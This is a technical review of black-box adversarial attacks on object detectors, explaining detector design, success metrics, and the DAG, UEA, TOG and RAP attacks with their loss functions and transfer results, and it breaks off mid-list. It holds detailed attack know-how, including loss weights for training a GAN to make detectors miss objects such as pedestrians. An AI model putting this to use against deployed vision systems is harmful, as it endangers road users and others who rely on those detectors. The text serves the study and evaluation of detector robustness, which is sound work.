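# Transfer-based and GAN-generated attacks on black-box object detectors: training costs and limits of success

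## What is a black-box attack on an object detector?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each one and gives it a label such as "person" or "car". Autonomous vehicles, robots and surveillance cameras rely on such models. An adversarial attack alters the image so that the detector makes a mistake, such as missing a pedestrian or reporting a car on an empty road. The attack is black-box if the attacker has no access to the internals of the detector under attack (the victim), including its weights and its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in each pixel would change the output.

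Without gradients, the attacker can send images to the victim detector, read its outputs and adjust the images accordingly. Or the attacker can build the altered image using a surrogate, a different detector whose internals the attacker can access, and hope that the image causes errors in the victim too.

### From image to boxes

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a position, a size and a class. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write this as (b_x, b_y, b_h, b_w, c), where b_x and b_y are the coordinates of the box's top-left corner, b_h and b_w are its height and width, and c is the class label. Detectors usually also give each box a confidence score. Many calculate it by multiplying the class score by an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object.

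The image first passes through the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into feature maps (coarse grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and parts of objects). Developers rarely train a backbone from scratch. They usually take a network such as VGG16 or ResNet-50, already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and fine-tune it for detection. Detectors with quite different designs can therefore have the same backbone. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) observe this of Faster R-CNN and SSD, two detectors common in the attack literature, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*.

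The steps after the backbone depend on the type of detector. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector of the same name that works in two stages. In the first, a small region proposal network slides over the feature map and places nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gets roughly 20,000 anchors. The network gives each one an objectness score and adjusts its edges. Removing duplicates leaves about 2,000 proposals. In normal use, the 300 highest-scoring proposals go on to the second stage, which classifies them and refines their boxes. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels directly across the feature map, which makes them faster.

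A detector's raw output contains far too many boxes, so two filters remove the excess. The first discards every box whose confidence score falls below a set threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Transformer detectors don't use the second filter, NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, in which a backbone feeds a transformer, a network whose attention layers relate every part of the image to every other part. The transformer has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each slot returns either one box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to produce duplicates. According to *Ultralytics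 YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), NMS-free designs have since reached the YOLO family, in YOLOv10 and YOLO26, but most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS.

All this makes a detector difficult to attack. An attacker has to change only one answer per image to fool an image classifier, but a detector that works from dense candidates has many overlapping boxes for the same object. If the attacker suppresses the best box, a slightly worse one may survive the filters and replace it. In *A Large-Scale Multiple-Objective Method for Black-Box Attack against Object Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of many earlier attacks to this problem. A detector's weak points also depend on its design. For example, a one-stage detector has no region proposals for an attack to corrupt.

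### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x so that the detector's output on x + δ is wrong. Usually the attacker keeps the size of δ within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget, so that the change is hard to notice. The most common measure of size is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, every pixel value may change by up to 8. Other norms count the altered pixels (L0) or measure the overall size of the change (L2).

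In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one region of the image, often a rectangle on the object, but can put any pattern there. People can see a patch, but attackers can print some patches and use them outdoors, which is hardly possible with a faint pattern spread over a whole digital image. Some perturbations work on only one image, while a universal perturbation is meant to work on any image.

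The usual terms for an attacker's level of access come from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to submit inputs and read the results. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. Nguyen and colleagues use more specific definitions for attacks that transfer from one detector to another. They call an attack gray-box if the victim differs from the surrogate, the detector used to build the attack, only in backbone, image resolution or training data. They call it black-box only if the victim uses a different detection algorithm. These labels are hard to apply consistently. Their table lists the attack by Wei and colleagues as white-box, although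 Wei and colleagues also tested it on a detector they had not used to build it.

A transfer attack builds a perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it to the victim. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends the victim no queries while making the image. A query attack uses the victim's outputs. Score-based versions use confidence scores to estimate which changes help, while decision-based versions see only the final labels. Attacks on detectors often need more output, since most black-box attacks require a steady supply of box coordinates or confidence scores (*Out-of-the-box*, 2025). Sending many queries also takes time and may expose the attacker.

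The two approaches can be combined. NIST describes attackers who train a surrogate model on the victim's outputs and then transfer attacks from it. These attackers still query the victim, but they do so earlier, to train the surrogate. Any description of a transfer attack therefore has to include where the surrogate came from.

Once a surrogate is at hand, the attacker can follow its gradients step by step for each new image. This is an iterative attack, and it needs no further training. The alternative is to train a network that produces the altered image in one go, and here attackers have borrowed the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G outputs images. The discriminator D receives both real images and G's outputs, and estimates for each the probability that it is real. In the version that Wei and colleagues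 use, G takes a clean image I and returns an altered one, and the two networks share the objective

E[log D(I)] + E[log(1 − D(G(I)))],

where E means the average over the training images. Training adjusts D to raise this number and G to lower it, which pushes G towards images that D cannot separate from clean ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest. A GAN on its own attacks nothing, and most GANs simply make pictures.) To turn the GAN into a weapon, the attacker adds a further term to the objective that rewards G when the surrogate errs on its output. After training the attacker discards D, and G converts each new image in a single forward pass.

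### When has an attack succeeded?

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Judging an attack on a detector also requires a rule for which predicted boxes count as correct. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 50 pixels to the right. They share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. A common rule accepts a predicted box if its label is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. This rule would reject the shifted box, although half of it lies inside the true box.

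An accepted box is a true positive (TP), any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and an object without an accepted box is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of objects found. To score a detector on one class, evaluators rank its boxes by confidence, work down the list and plot precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision. Its mean over all classes is mAP, which an attack aims to lower. Some evaluations fix the IoU threshold at 0.5 and others average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so mAP figures from different papers may not be comparable. Clean scores also differ, so it often helps to report the relative mAP drop, the share of the clean score that the attack removes. Falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and from 0.40 to 0.20 are both relative drops of 50%.

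Attack success rate has no single definition. Nguyen and colleagues note that reporting the share of successfully attacked images requires first defining success, and they cite a team that counted an image only if the attack suppressed every box in it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, give the usual object-level formula, which is one minus the share of objects that still have an accepted box. For traffic scenes, they propose a different rate that counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, meaning that no predicted box touches the person's true box.

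An invented image shows how much these rules can differ. Three pedestrians stand well apart. On the clean photograph the detector finds all three with good boxes, so average precision is 1.00, which is also the mAP because there is only one class. After the attack, the left pedestrian has no box. The middle one has a box with confidence 0.85, but it covers only the upper body and has an IoU of 0.4 with the true box. The right one keeps a good box with confidence 0.75. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, the 0.85 box comes first and is a false positive, so precision and recall are both zero at that point. The 0.75 box is a true positive, which raises precision to 1/2 and recall to 1/3. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17.

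| Question | Answer for the attacked image |
|---|---|
| How many people have no box touching them? | 1 of 3 |
| How many people lack an accepted box? | 2 of 3 |
| Has every box disappeared? | No: the attack failed |
| Is at least one person completely hidden? | Yes: the attack succeeded |
| What happened to mAP? | It fell from 1.00 to 0.17, a relative drop of 83% |

So the same attack hid one pedestrian, counted as a failure on the image under one rule and a success under another, and removed most of the mAP. The mAP also depends on the confidence scores of the boxes. If the upper-body box had scored 0.70 instead of 0.85, it would have ranked below the good box, and the mAP would have been 0.33 with the same boxes on the image.

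Cao and colleagues show that this happens with real patches. In their examples, mAP falls almost to zero while no person is entirely missed, because the patch breaks one good box into several poor ones or shrinks it. They argue that a car would still brake for such a box, and that mAP therefore overstates the danger. That seems right for braking, though a system that judges distance from the size of a box might still go wrong. Another remedy is to report the kinds of error separately, since mAP combines them. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns patches for radar images, reports the share of missed objects and the number of false alarms per image alongside mAP. On the detector used to build it, the patch caused 41% of objects to be missed and left about one false alarm per image.

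Much of the evidence on transfer nevertheless consists of mAP figures. Wei and colleagues define success for each object as a drop in IoU below 0.5 or a change of label, but they report the fall in mAP over a whole test set. A large fall shows that the attack did serious damage on average, but not how likely it is that the detector will miss a particular pedestrian.

### Two criticisms and four kinds of training

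Chan and Cheng (2022) introduced EvoAttack, a genetic search that queries the victim detector. They objected that the GAN attack by Wei and colleagues requires a surrogate, "thus resulting in additional training overhead", and that "transferability attacks do not guarantee success". In their view, the field still lacked a true black-box attack on detectors, one that needs no information specific to the model or the data. The longer journal version, *Evoattack* by Chan and Cheng (2025), still describes their method as model- and data-agnostic.

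A single image on which a transferred perturbation fails is enough to prove the objection about guarantees, so proving it is not very informative. Defenders and attackers would rather know how often transfer fails and against which victim detectors. The objection about overhead is harder to judge because "training" can refer to four different jobs, and Chan and Cheng name only one of them.

An attacker may need to train a surrogate detector, unless a suitable one with published weights can be downloaded. Wei and colleagues used public code to train two detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 (an SSD that works on 300-pixel images), on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes. Only Faster R-CNN served as the surrogate. SSD300 was the victim, so training it was part of the test and not something the attack required.

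A GAN attack requires training a generator, even when a ready-made surrogate is available. In the GAN attack, the generator reached its best weights after six passes over 5,011 VOC images. An iterative transfer attack also needs a surrogate but no generator, so describing both attacks only as surrogate-based leaves out the additional training that distinguishes GAN attacks.

A new dataset may have different-looking images and a different list of classes. When Wei and colleagues moved from VOC photographs to ImageNet VID, a set of video clips with 30 classes, they retrained both detectors on the new data. The owner of a real victim detector would retrain it anyway, but the attacker needs to know whether the old surrogate and the old generator are still good enough for the new images. Each has to be checked separately, because only one of them could need retraining.

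The GAN attack needed no retraining for a new victim on familiar data. The researchers trained its generator against Faster R-CNN and used the resulting images unchanged on SSD300. The purpose of transfer, as Cao and colleagues describe it for patches, is to move the work from queries at attack time to training beforehand. Whether this saves work overall depends on how many victims one round of training can serve. A generator that takes a day to train and then works on fifty detectors needs little training time per detector, while one that needs another day for each detector loses most of its advantage over an attack that queries the victim directly.

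## How does a GAN learn to attack a detector?

Wei and colleagues named their GAN attack Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). It is "unified" because the same altered image is meant to fool both two-stage and one-stage detectors, and "efficient" because a generator produces that image in a single pass. UEA takes its two networks from AdvGAN, which attacks image classifiers, and part of its training objective from DAG, an iterative attack on detectors that was slow and transferred poorly. It adds a new loss term that trains the generator to damage the features inside the backbone.

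### Generators that attack classifiers

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, presented AdvGAN. Its generator G takes a clean image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes to two other networks. The discriminator estimates whether it is a real image, and the classifier f under attack gives it a label. If the attacker wants f to output a particular wrong class t, training adjusts G to lower

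L = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)] + α L_GAN + β E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)].

The first term is small when the classifier outputs t. The second is the GAN loss, over which the generator and discriminator compete. The third is zero when the L2 size of the perturbation is below a chosen value c and grows as the size rises above c, so it discourages large changes without ruling them out. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

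Training G requires the gradients of the classifier f, because G learns from how f's error changes with each pixel. Once trained, G can alter images without access to f. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". Their generator produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, while an attack that optimised each image separately needed more than three hours. They acknowledge that training G takes additional time, which the comparison leaves out.

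To attack a victim they could only query, Xiao and colleagues first made a surrogate by distillation. They recorded the victim's outputs on many images and trained a local classifier to imitate them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training G once against the finished surrogate gave success rates of only 10% and 13% on two victims. The rates rose to 79% and 82% when they alternated between updating G against the surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the victim's answers to G's newest images. This attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not, because images that G learns to make against the surrogate must also fool the victim. The repeated queries make the surrogate match the victim more closely on the kind of image G produces.

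The attack also worked better when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the surrogate's architecture matched one of three victims. Without the repeated queries, the attack succeeded on 87% of images against that victim and on only 31% and 67% against the other two. Success rates were lower still, between 6% and 29%, when the team trained G on ordinary classifiers and tried its images on versions trained to resist adversarial examples.

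In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) built a similar generator without a discriminator. They trained it only on a "fooling loss", which rewards wrong answers from the classifier, and scaled its output to keep the perturbation within the budget. Adding a discriminator's loss made the results worse. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where leaving out the GAN term cut the success rate from 98.3% to 91.1% at the same budget. A generator can evidently learn to attack without a discriminator, but whether adding one helps seems to depend on the set-up.

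The same work gave early evidence that perturbations transfer less well between different architectures. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators to produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every ImageNet photograph, and counted how often it changed a classifier's answer. A perturbation trained on VGG16 changed 93.9% of answers on VGG16 itself and 89.6% on VGG19, a deeper network of the same family, but 52.2% on ResNet-152, which has a different architecture. A perturbation trained on ResNet-152 changed 31.9% of answers on VGG16. Training on VGG16 and VGG19 together raised the rate on ResNet-152 only slightly, to 54.1%. The experiments covered classification and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, and left other tasks to future work.

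### DAG attacks one image at a time

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had already attacked detectors without a generator. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats Faster R-CNN as a classifier that runs once for every region proposal. Each proposal t_n has a correct class l_n, and DAG assigns it a random wrong class l′_n. Let f_c(x, t_n) be the score that the detector gives to class c for that proposal. DAG looks for a perturbation δ that lowers

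Σ_n [f_{l_n}(x + δ, t_n) − f_{l′_n}(x + δ, t_n)].

Each difference is positive only while the correct class outscores the chosen wrong class. In every iteration, DAG finds the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly and computes the gradient of the sum over those proposals. It scales this gradient so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, then adds the result to the image. It stops when no correctly classified proposals remain, or after 150 iterations.

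Changing the image to fool the detector also changes which regions it proposes, and it may classify the new proposals correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore relaxed the filter that removes overlapping proposals, raising its IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so a new proposal is likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked.

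On a VGG16 Faster R-CNN, DAG took an average of 41 iterations per image and cut mAP from 0.69 to 0.06. Shuffling the rows and columns of the finished perturbations removed almost all of the effect. Shuffling kept the same pixel changes but reordered them, so the damage came from their pattern.

Xie and colleagues then applied these perturbations to other detectors:

| Detector tested | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under DAG |
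|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the surrogate itself) | VGG16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN with more training data | VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | ZFNet | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| R-FCN, another two-stage detector | ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| R-FCN | ResNet-101 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A victim detector with the same backbone and more training data lost a third of its mAP, while one with a different backbone lost about 4–5%, even when it was another Faster R-CNN. Summing the perturbations from four different networks worked better, cutting the ResNet-101 detector's mAP from 0.80 to 0.65 on a separate set of 110 images.

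Xie and colleagues also tested whether sharing a backbone or sharing a task matters more for transfer. Perturbations built on a segmentation network with a VGG16 backbone lowered the score of a VGG16 Faster R-CNN from 0.69 to 0.56 on another test set. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone lowered it only to 0.67. The shared backbone mattered more, which suggests attacking the backbone directly.

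### The four terms of the UEA objective

UEA uses the AdvGAN networks. The generator is an encoder-decoder, which compresses an image and builds a new one from the compressed version. The discriminator resembles ResNet-32, a small classifier. UEA's generator outputs the whole altered image G(I), whereas AdvGAN's outputs a perturbation. The surrogate is a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone.

In each training step, the generator alters some photographs and the discriminator compares them with clean ones. The altered photographs also pass through Faster R-CNN, whose own weights stay fixed. The training program reads the detector's feature maps, proposals and class scores and combines everything into one number. It follows the gradient of that number back through the detector to the generator, then adjusts the generator to lower it. With the weights from Wei and colleagues' published version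 of 2019, the number is

L = L_cGAN + 0.05 L_L2 + L_DAG + 0.0001 L_Fea(conv3-3) + 0.0002 L_Fea(conv4-2),

where conv3-3 and conv4-2 are two layers in the middle of VGG16.

**The GAN loss**, L_cGAN, is the usual adversarial loss, in which the generator is trained against a discriminator. The "c" stands for conditional, because the generator starts from a given image. This loss pushes the generator towards realistic images and can be computed without the detector.

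**The similarity loss**, L_L2 = E[‖I − G(I)‖₂], measures the overall distance between the clean and the altered image. It trains the generator to keep its output close to the original and also needs no detector. It penalizes changes but doesn't limit their size, so the generator can make a large change if this lowers the other loss terms enough. UEA therefore has no fixed perturbation budget.

**The class loss** comes from DAG:

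L_DAG = E[Σ_n (f_{l_n}(X, t_n) − f_{l′_n}(X, t_n))],

where X is the feature map that Faster R-CNN extracts from the image. The sum covers only proposals with a score of at least 0.7. It pushes the generator to make Faster R-CNN mislabel its proposals, and it needs the detector's proposals, class scores and gradients. Nothing in this term aims directly at SSD300, which has no proposals.

**The feature loss** is the new part. For a layer m it is

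L_Fea = E[‖A_m ∘ (X_m − R_m)‖₂].

X_m is the altered image's feature map at that layer, R_m is a map of the same size filled with random values that stay fixed throughout training, and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The loss is small when the features resemble the random map, so minimizing it trains the generator to replace traces of edges, textures and object parts with noise. This leaves little useful information for the detector's later stages, whether they classify proposals or predict boxes directly.

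The attention weights A_m concentrate this damage on the objects. To compute them, the program takes the 300 highest-scoring proposals, adds the scores of those that cover each pixel, and divides by the total number of proposals. It then resizes the resulting map to fit the layer. Suppose there were only three proposals, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A pixel inside only the first two boxes would get a weight of (0.9 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.57, and a background pixel inside only the third would get about 0.03. The loss would weight a feature on the object 17 times as heavily as one in the background.

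The feature loss needs the backbone and its gradients, and it needs the region proposal network only for the attention weights. The first version of the attack, which Wei and colleagues described in their 2018 preprint, had no attention weights, so an attacker could in principle compute its feature loss with a publicly available VGG16 and no detector. Wei and colleagues did not test this, and took the features from Faster R-CNN.

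### Results on photographs

Wei and colleagues tested the trained generator on 4,952 PASCAL VOC photographs that were not in its training set. UEA and DAG both lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.70 to 0.05. Both attacks use this detector's gradients, so this is a white-box result. On SSD300, which tested transfer, DAG lowered mAP only from 0.68 to 0.64, while UEA lowered it to 0.20. These are relative drops of 6% and 71%. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image, not counting the generator's training, and DAG took 9.3 seconds.

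The ablation, which removes parts of the training objective to measure what each contributes, complicates the explanation. The published version plots the results for each object class. Training with the class loss alone worked well on Faster R-CNN but had a limited effect on SSD300, and adding the feature loss made the attack on SSD300 much stronger. The preprint by Wei and colleagues gives overall figures for the version without attention weights. It also reports the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the altered image and the original, which is 1.00 when they are identical.

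| Attack in the 2018 preprint | SSIM | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DAG | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| UEA, class loss only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| UEA, both losses | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| UEA, feature loss only | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Training with the feature loss alone produced stronger attacks than training with the full objective, even against Faster R-CNN, the detector for which the class loss was designed. Wei and colleagues still preferred the full objective because it kept the images closer to the originals.

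However, every attack that lowered SSD300's mAP more also lowered SSIM more, meaning that it changed the images more. The feature loss may transfer well because it targets the shared backbone, but almost any well-designed perturbation might also transfer better if it were larger, even though the shuffled DAG perturbations showed that size alone is not enough. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by comparing the attacks at the same perturbation budget, but they did not.

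They argued that the difference in perturbation size hardly matters to people, because the altered images from both attacks look much like the originals. Yet when they displayed the perturbations on their own, they had to magnify DAG's tenfold to make them visible, while UEA's were obvious without magnification. The published version reports no SSIM and relies on example images. Some of these favour UEA. On a photograph of a motorbike, for example, DAG ran for 81 iterations and left visible marks, but on one of a cat, DAG needed only one iteration and left none.

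A generator trained on the class loss alone lowered SSD300's score to 0.48, while DAG, which pursues nearly the same goal, lowered it only to 0.64. Wei and colleagues say that DAG overfits to Faster R-CNN because it optimises each image separately. That is plausible, since a generator has to find patterns that work on thousands of photographs and is less able to fit the quirks of any one image. But the generator again made larger changes than DAG, so these results don't show whether overfitting explains the difference.

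The ablation also doesn't show how much the attention weights helped. SSD300's mAP under attack fell from 0.28 in the preprint to 0.20 in the published version, but the researchers had both added attention weights and multiplied the weight of the feature loss by five. Some of that fivefold increase may only compensate for the attention weights, which are at most 1 and so shrink the feature loss. The stronger attack could come from either change or from both.

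It is also unclear whether UEA needs a discriminator, because every variant that Wei and colleagues tested had one. Given the conflicting findings on classifiers, a generator trained with only the similarity, class and feature losses might have done as well. It would save as much time, because the saving comes from the single pass through the generator.

### Results on video

A fast generator is most useful on video, where an attacker may have to alter every frame. At 9.3 seconds per image, DAG would need more than four minutes for ten seconds of video at just three frames a second. Wei and colleagues used ImageNet VID, which has 759 training clips and 138 test clips, and ran their retrained detectors on every frame. UEA cut Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 mAP and SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. (In the Wei and colleagues preprint, SSD300 fell to 0.11.)

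The reported time for video is 0.3 seconds, thirty times the figure for photographs. The paper defines this as the time per frame, which would be too slow for live video at 25 or 30 frames a second. But Wei and colleagues also write that UEA can alter a 100-frame video in one second, or 0.01 seconds per frame. They do not explain the difference.

They also do not state in either version whether they retrained the generator for VID. They describe generator training in detail only for the VOC photographs. If they reused that generator, one round of training would have served for two datasets with different classes and for two detectors with new weights, which would be remarkable. If they trained a new one, the video experiment shows only that the method works on a second dataset.

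The numbers fit a new generator somewhat better than an old one. Faster R-CNN lost 93% of its mAP on VID, the same share as on VOC, where the generator had trained against that detector. On VID, an old generator would have faced a Faster R-CNN with different weights, and Xie and colleagues had found that DAG was much weaker against different weights, even with the same architecture and overlapping training data. This is only a hint, since a generator may work better against new weights than DAG does. Until someone establishes which generator was used, the VID results are weak evidence that an attacker can avoid retraining, and Chan and Cheng's objection about overhead depends mainly on whether that is possible.

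### Why one victim is a narrow test

Wei and colleagues expected UEA to transfer because Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both use VGG16. The weights were not identical, since each detector had its own fine-tuned copy and SSD300 had trained on additional photographs, but an attack that disrupts the features of one copy has a good chance of disrupting those of the other. When the researchers visualised features from the fourth block of VGG16, UEA had visibly damaged them. On their example images, Faster R-CNN found no objects, and SSD300 found either nothing or the wrong objects.

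The UEA paper concludes from this result that UEA can, in theory, attack a large class of detectors, because most detectors use a feature network. But SSD300 had the same feature network as the surrogate. The experiment shows that UEA can transfer from a two-stage to a one-stage detector, a real advance over DAG, which could not. It doesn't show whether UEA can transfer from one backbone to another. Under the definition by Nguyen and colleagues, SSD300 still counts as a black-box victim because its detection algorithm differs from the surrogate's, even though the attacker already had its feature network.

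Earlier results gave reason to doubt that UEA would transfer to other networks. DAG's perturbations barely affected detectors with ResNet backbones, and the universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues lost over 40% of their effect between VGG16 and ResNet-152. Neither attack used UEA's feature loss, so these results don't prove that UEA would fail. But a loss that targets two particular layers of VGG16 could depend on that network even more than a loss on the final class scores does. Later researchers tested UEA independently, and *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* compares it with DAG and two other attacks.

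Wei and colleagues could have run a harder test in 2019. They mention a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone that scored 0.73 mAP on VID, far above the two detectors they attacked. They left it out because they wanted to measure the attack, not the quality of the detector, and said they expected even larger drops on more advanced detectors.

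## How did the GAN attack perform when others tested it?

Wei and colleagues tested whether UEA transferred to one victim, which had the same backbone as the surrogate. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on four victims, two of them with other backbones, and compared it with three iterative attacks. UEA transferred better than all three. But it removed only 38% of SSD300's mAP, compared with 71% in the original paper, and it distorted the images far more than the other attacks.

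### Four attacks on Faster R-CNN

The comparison covered five detectors and used the 4,952 test photographs from PASCAL VOC. Faster R-CNN, SSD300 and SSD512 (an SSD for 512-pixel images) all used a VGG16 backbone. The other two were versions of YOLOv3, one with a Darknet53 backbone and one with the smaller MobileNetV1.

Besides UEA and DAG, Chow and colleagues ran Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) and their own Targeted Objectness Gradient attack, from *TOG* (2020). RAP lowers the objectness scores of Faster R-CNN's region proposals and shifts their boxes out of place.

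TOG turns a detector's training around. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L, which adds up the errors in objectness, box position and class. TOG leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase L:

x_{t+1} = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, O(x)))].

Here x_t is the image after t steps, O(x) is the list of objects in the clean image and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. Π then cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. TOG took ten steps per image, and no pixel value changed by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

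Since every detector has a training loss of this kind, an attacker can use any of the five as the surrogate for TOG. UEA, DAG and RAP need region proposals, so here they could only use Faster R-CNN. The table shows white-box results on that detector, with mAP as a percentage (67.37 rather than 0.67).

| Attack | mAP (clean: 67.37) | Seconds per image | Largest pixel change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
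| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.652 |

The times include the 0.14 seconds Faster R-CNN needs to process an image. UEA therefore took about 0.03 seconds to make each image, not counting the generator's training, while TOG took about 1.5 seconds and DAG almost 8. This supports the claim that UEA is fast, but it was also the weakest of the four attacks. It left Faster R-CNN with more than three times the mAP that Wei and colleagues had reported under the attack.

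### The effect of image size

Much of that gap may come from the size of the images. UEA's generator outputs 300 by 300 pixels, while this Faster R-CNN took images of 600 by 600, so the testers had to enlarge UEA's output. They also ran Faster R-CNN at other input sizes and measured its mAP at each:

| Attack (size at which it was built) | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
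| No attack | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| UEA (300) | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.61 | 18.07 | 16.32 | 17.34 |
| TOG (600) | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
| RAP (600) | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| DAG (600) | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |

UEA removed 94% of the mAP at an input size of 300 pixels and 73% at 600 pixels. In the original paper, Wei and colleagues reported 93% but did not state the input size of their Faster R-CNN. If it was close to 300 pixels, the two white-box results agree.

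An attacker usually can't choose the victim's input size, so these losses matter in practice. UEA coped with them fairly well, since its relative drop stayed above 70% at every size. RAP lost most of its effect at every size except its own. TOG survived enlargement but not shrinking, which discards fine detail: at 300 pixels, its relative drop was only 23%. (For DAG at 600 pixels, Chow and colleagues give 2.84 here and 3.56 in the main comparison, without explaining the difference.)

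The testers resized images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixels without blending them, because they found it preserved the perturbations better. A real target system might well use a method that blends neighbouring pixels, and the attacks could lose more of their effect than these figures suggest.

### Transfer to four other detectors

To test transfer, Chow and colleagues used one detector, the surrogate, to make adversarial images and then tested them on the others. Each table cell gives the victim detector's mAP and its relative drop. The result is white-box when the surrogate and victim are the same detector.

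| Attack and surrogate | YOLOv3 Darknet53 | YOLOv3 MobileNetV1 | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| UEA, Faster R-CNN | 51.92 (38%) | 31.88 (56%) | 47.08 (38%) | 47.66 (40%) | 18.07 (73%) |
| RAP, Faster R-CNN | 81.80 (2%) | 69.45 (3%) | 75.77 (0.4%) | 76.84 (4%) | 4.78 (93%) |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 81.21 (3%) | 70.37 (2%) | 75.15 (1%) | 78.38 (2%) | 3.56 (95%) |
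| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 79.47 (5%) | 68.60 (5%) | 75.80 (0.4%) | 78.09 (2%) | 2.64 (96%) |
| TOG, SSD300 | 56.87 (32%) | 42.85 (40%) | 0.86 (99%) | 38.79 (51%) | 50.36 (25%) |
| TOG, SSD512 | 56.21 (33%) | 46.00 (36%) | 58.00 (24%) | 0.74 (99%) | 35.98 (47%) |
| TOG, YOLOv3 Darknet53 | 0.56 (99%) | 60.13 (16%) | 72.70 (4%) | 73.86 (7%) | 55.57 (18%) |
| TOG, YOLOv3 MobileNetV1 | 74.62 (11%) | 0.43 (99%) | 73.27 (4%) | 75.27 (6%) | 59.10 (12%) |

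With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the three iterative attacks barely transferred, while UEA removed 38% to 56% of the mAP on all four victims. Two of the victims did not use VGG16, so UEA can transfer between backbones, which the original experiments had left open. The result is more credible because it favours a rival to the testers' own attack, which they had an interest in making look good.

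The drop on SSD300 was still only about half as large as in the original paper. Image size doesn't explain this one, because SSD300 takes images of exactly the size that UEA's generator produces. The test photographs don't explain it either, since both teams used the 4,952 VOC test images. Several other differences remain:

- **The victim.** The SSD300 that Wei and colleagues trained had a clean mAP of 0.68, while the later one reached 0.76. The two copies had different weights, and the more accurate one may have been harder to fool.
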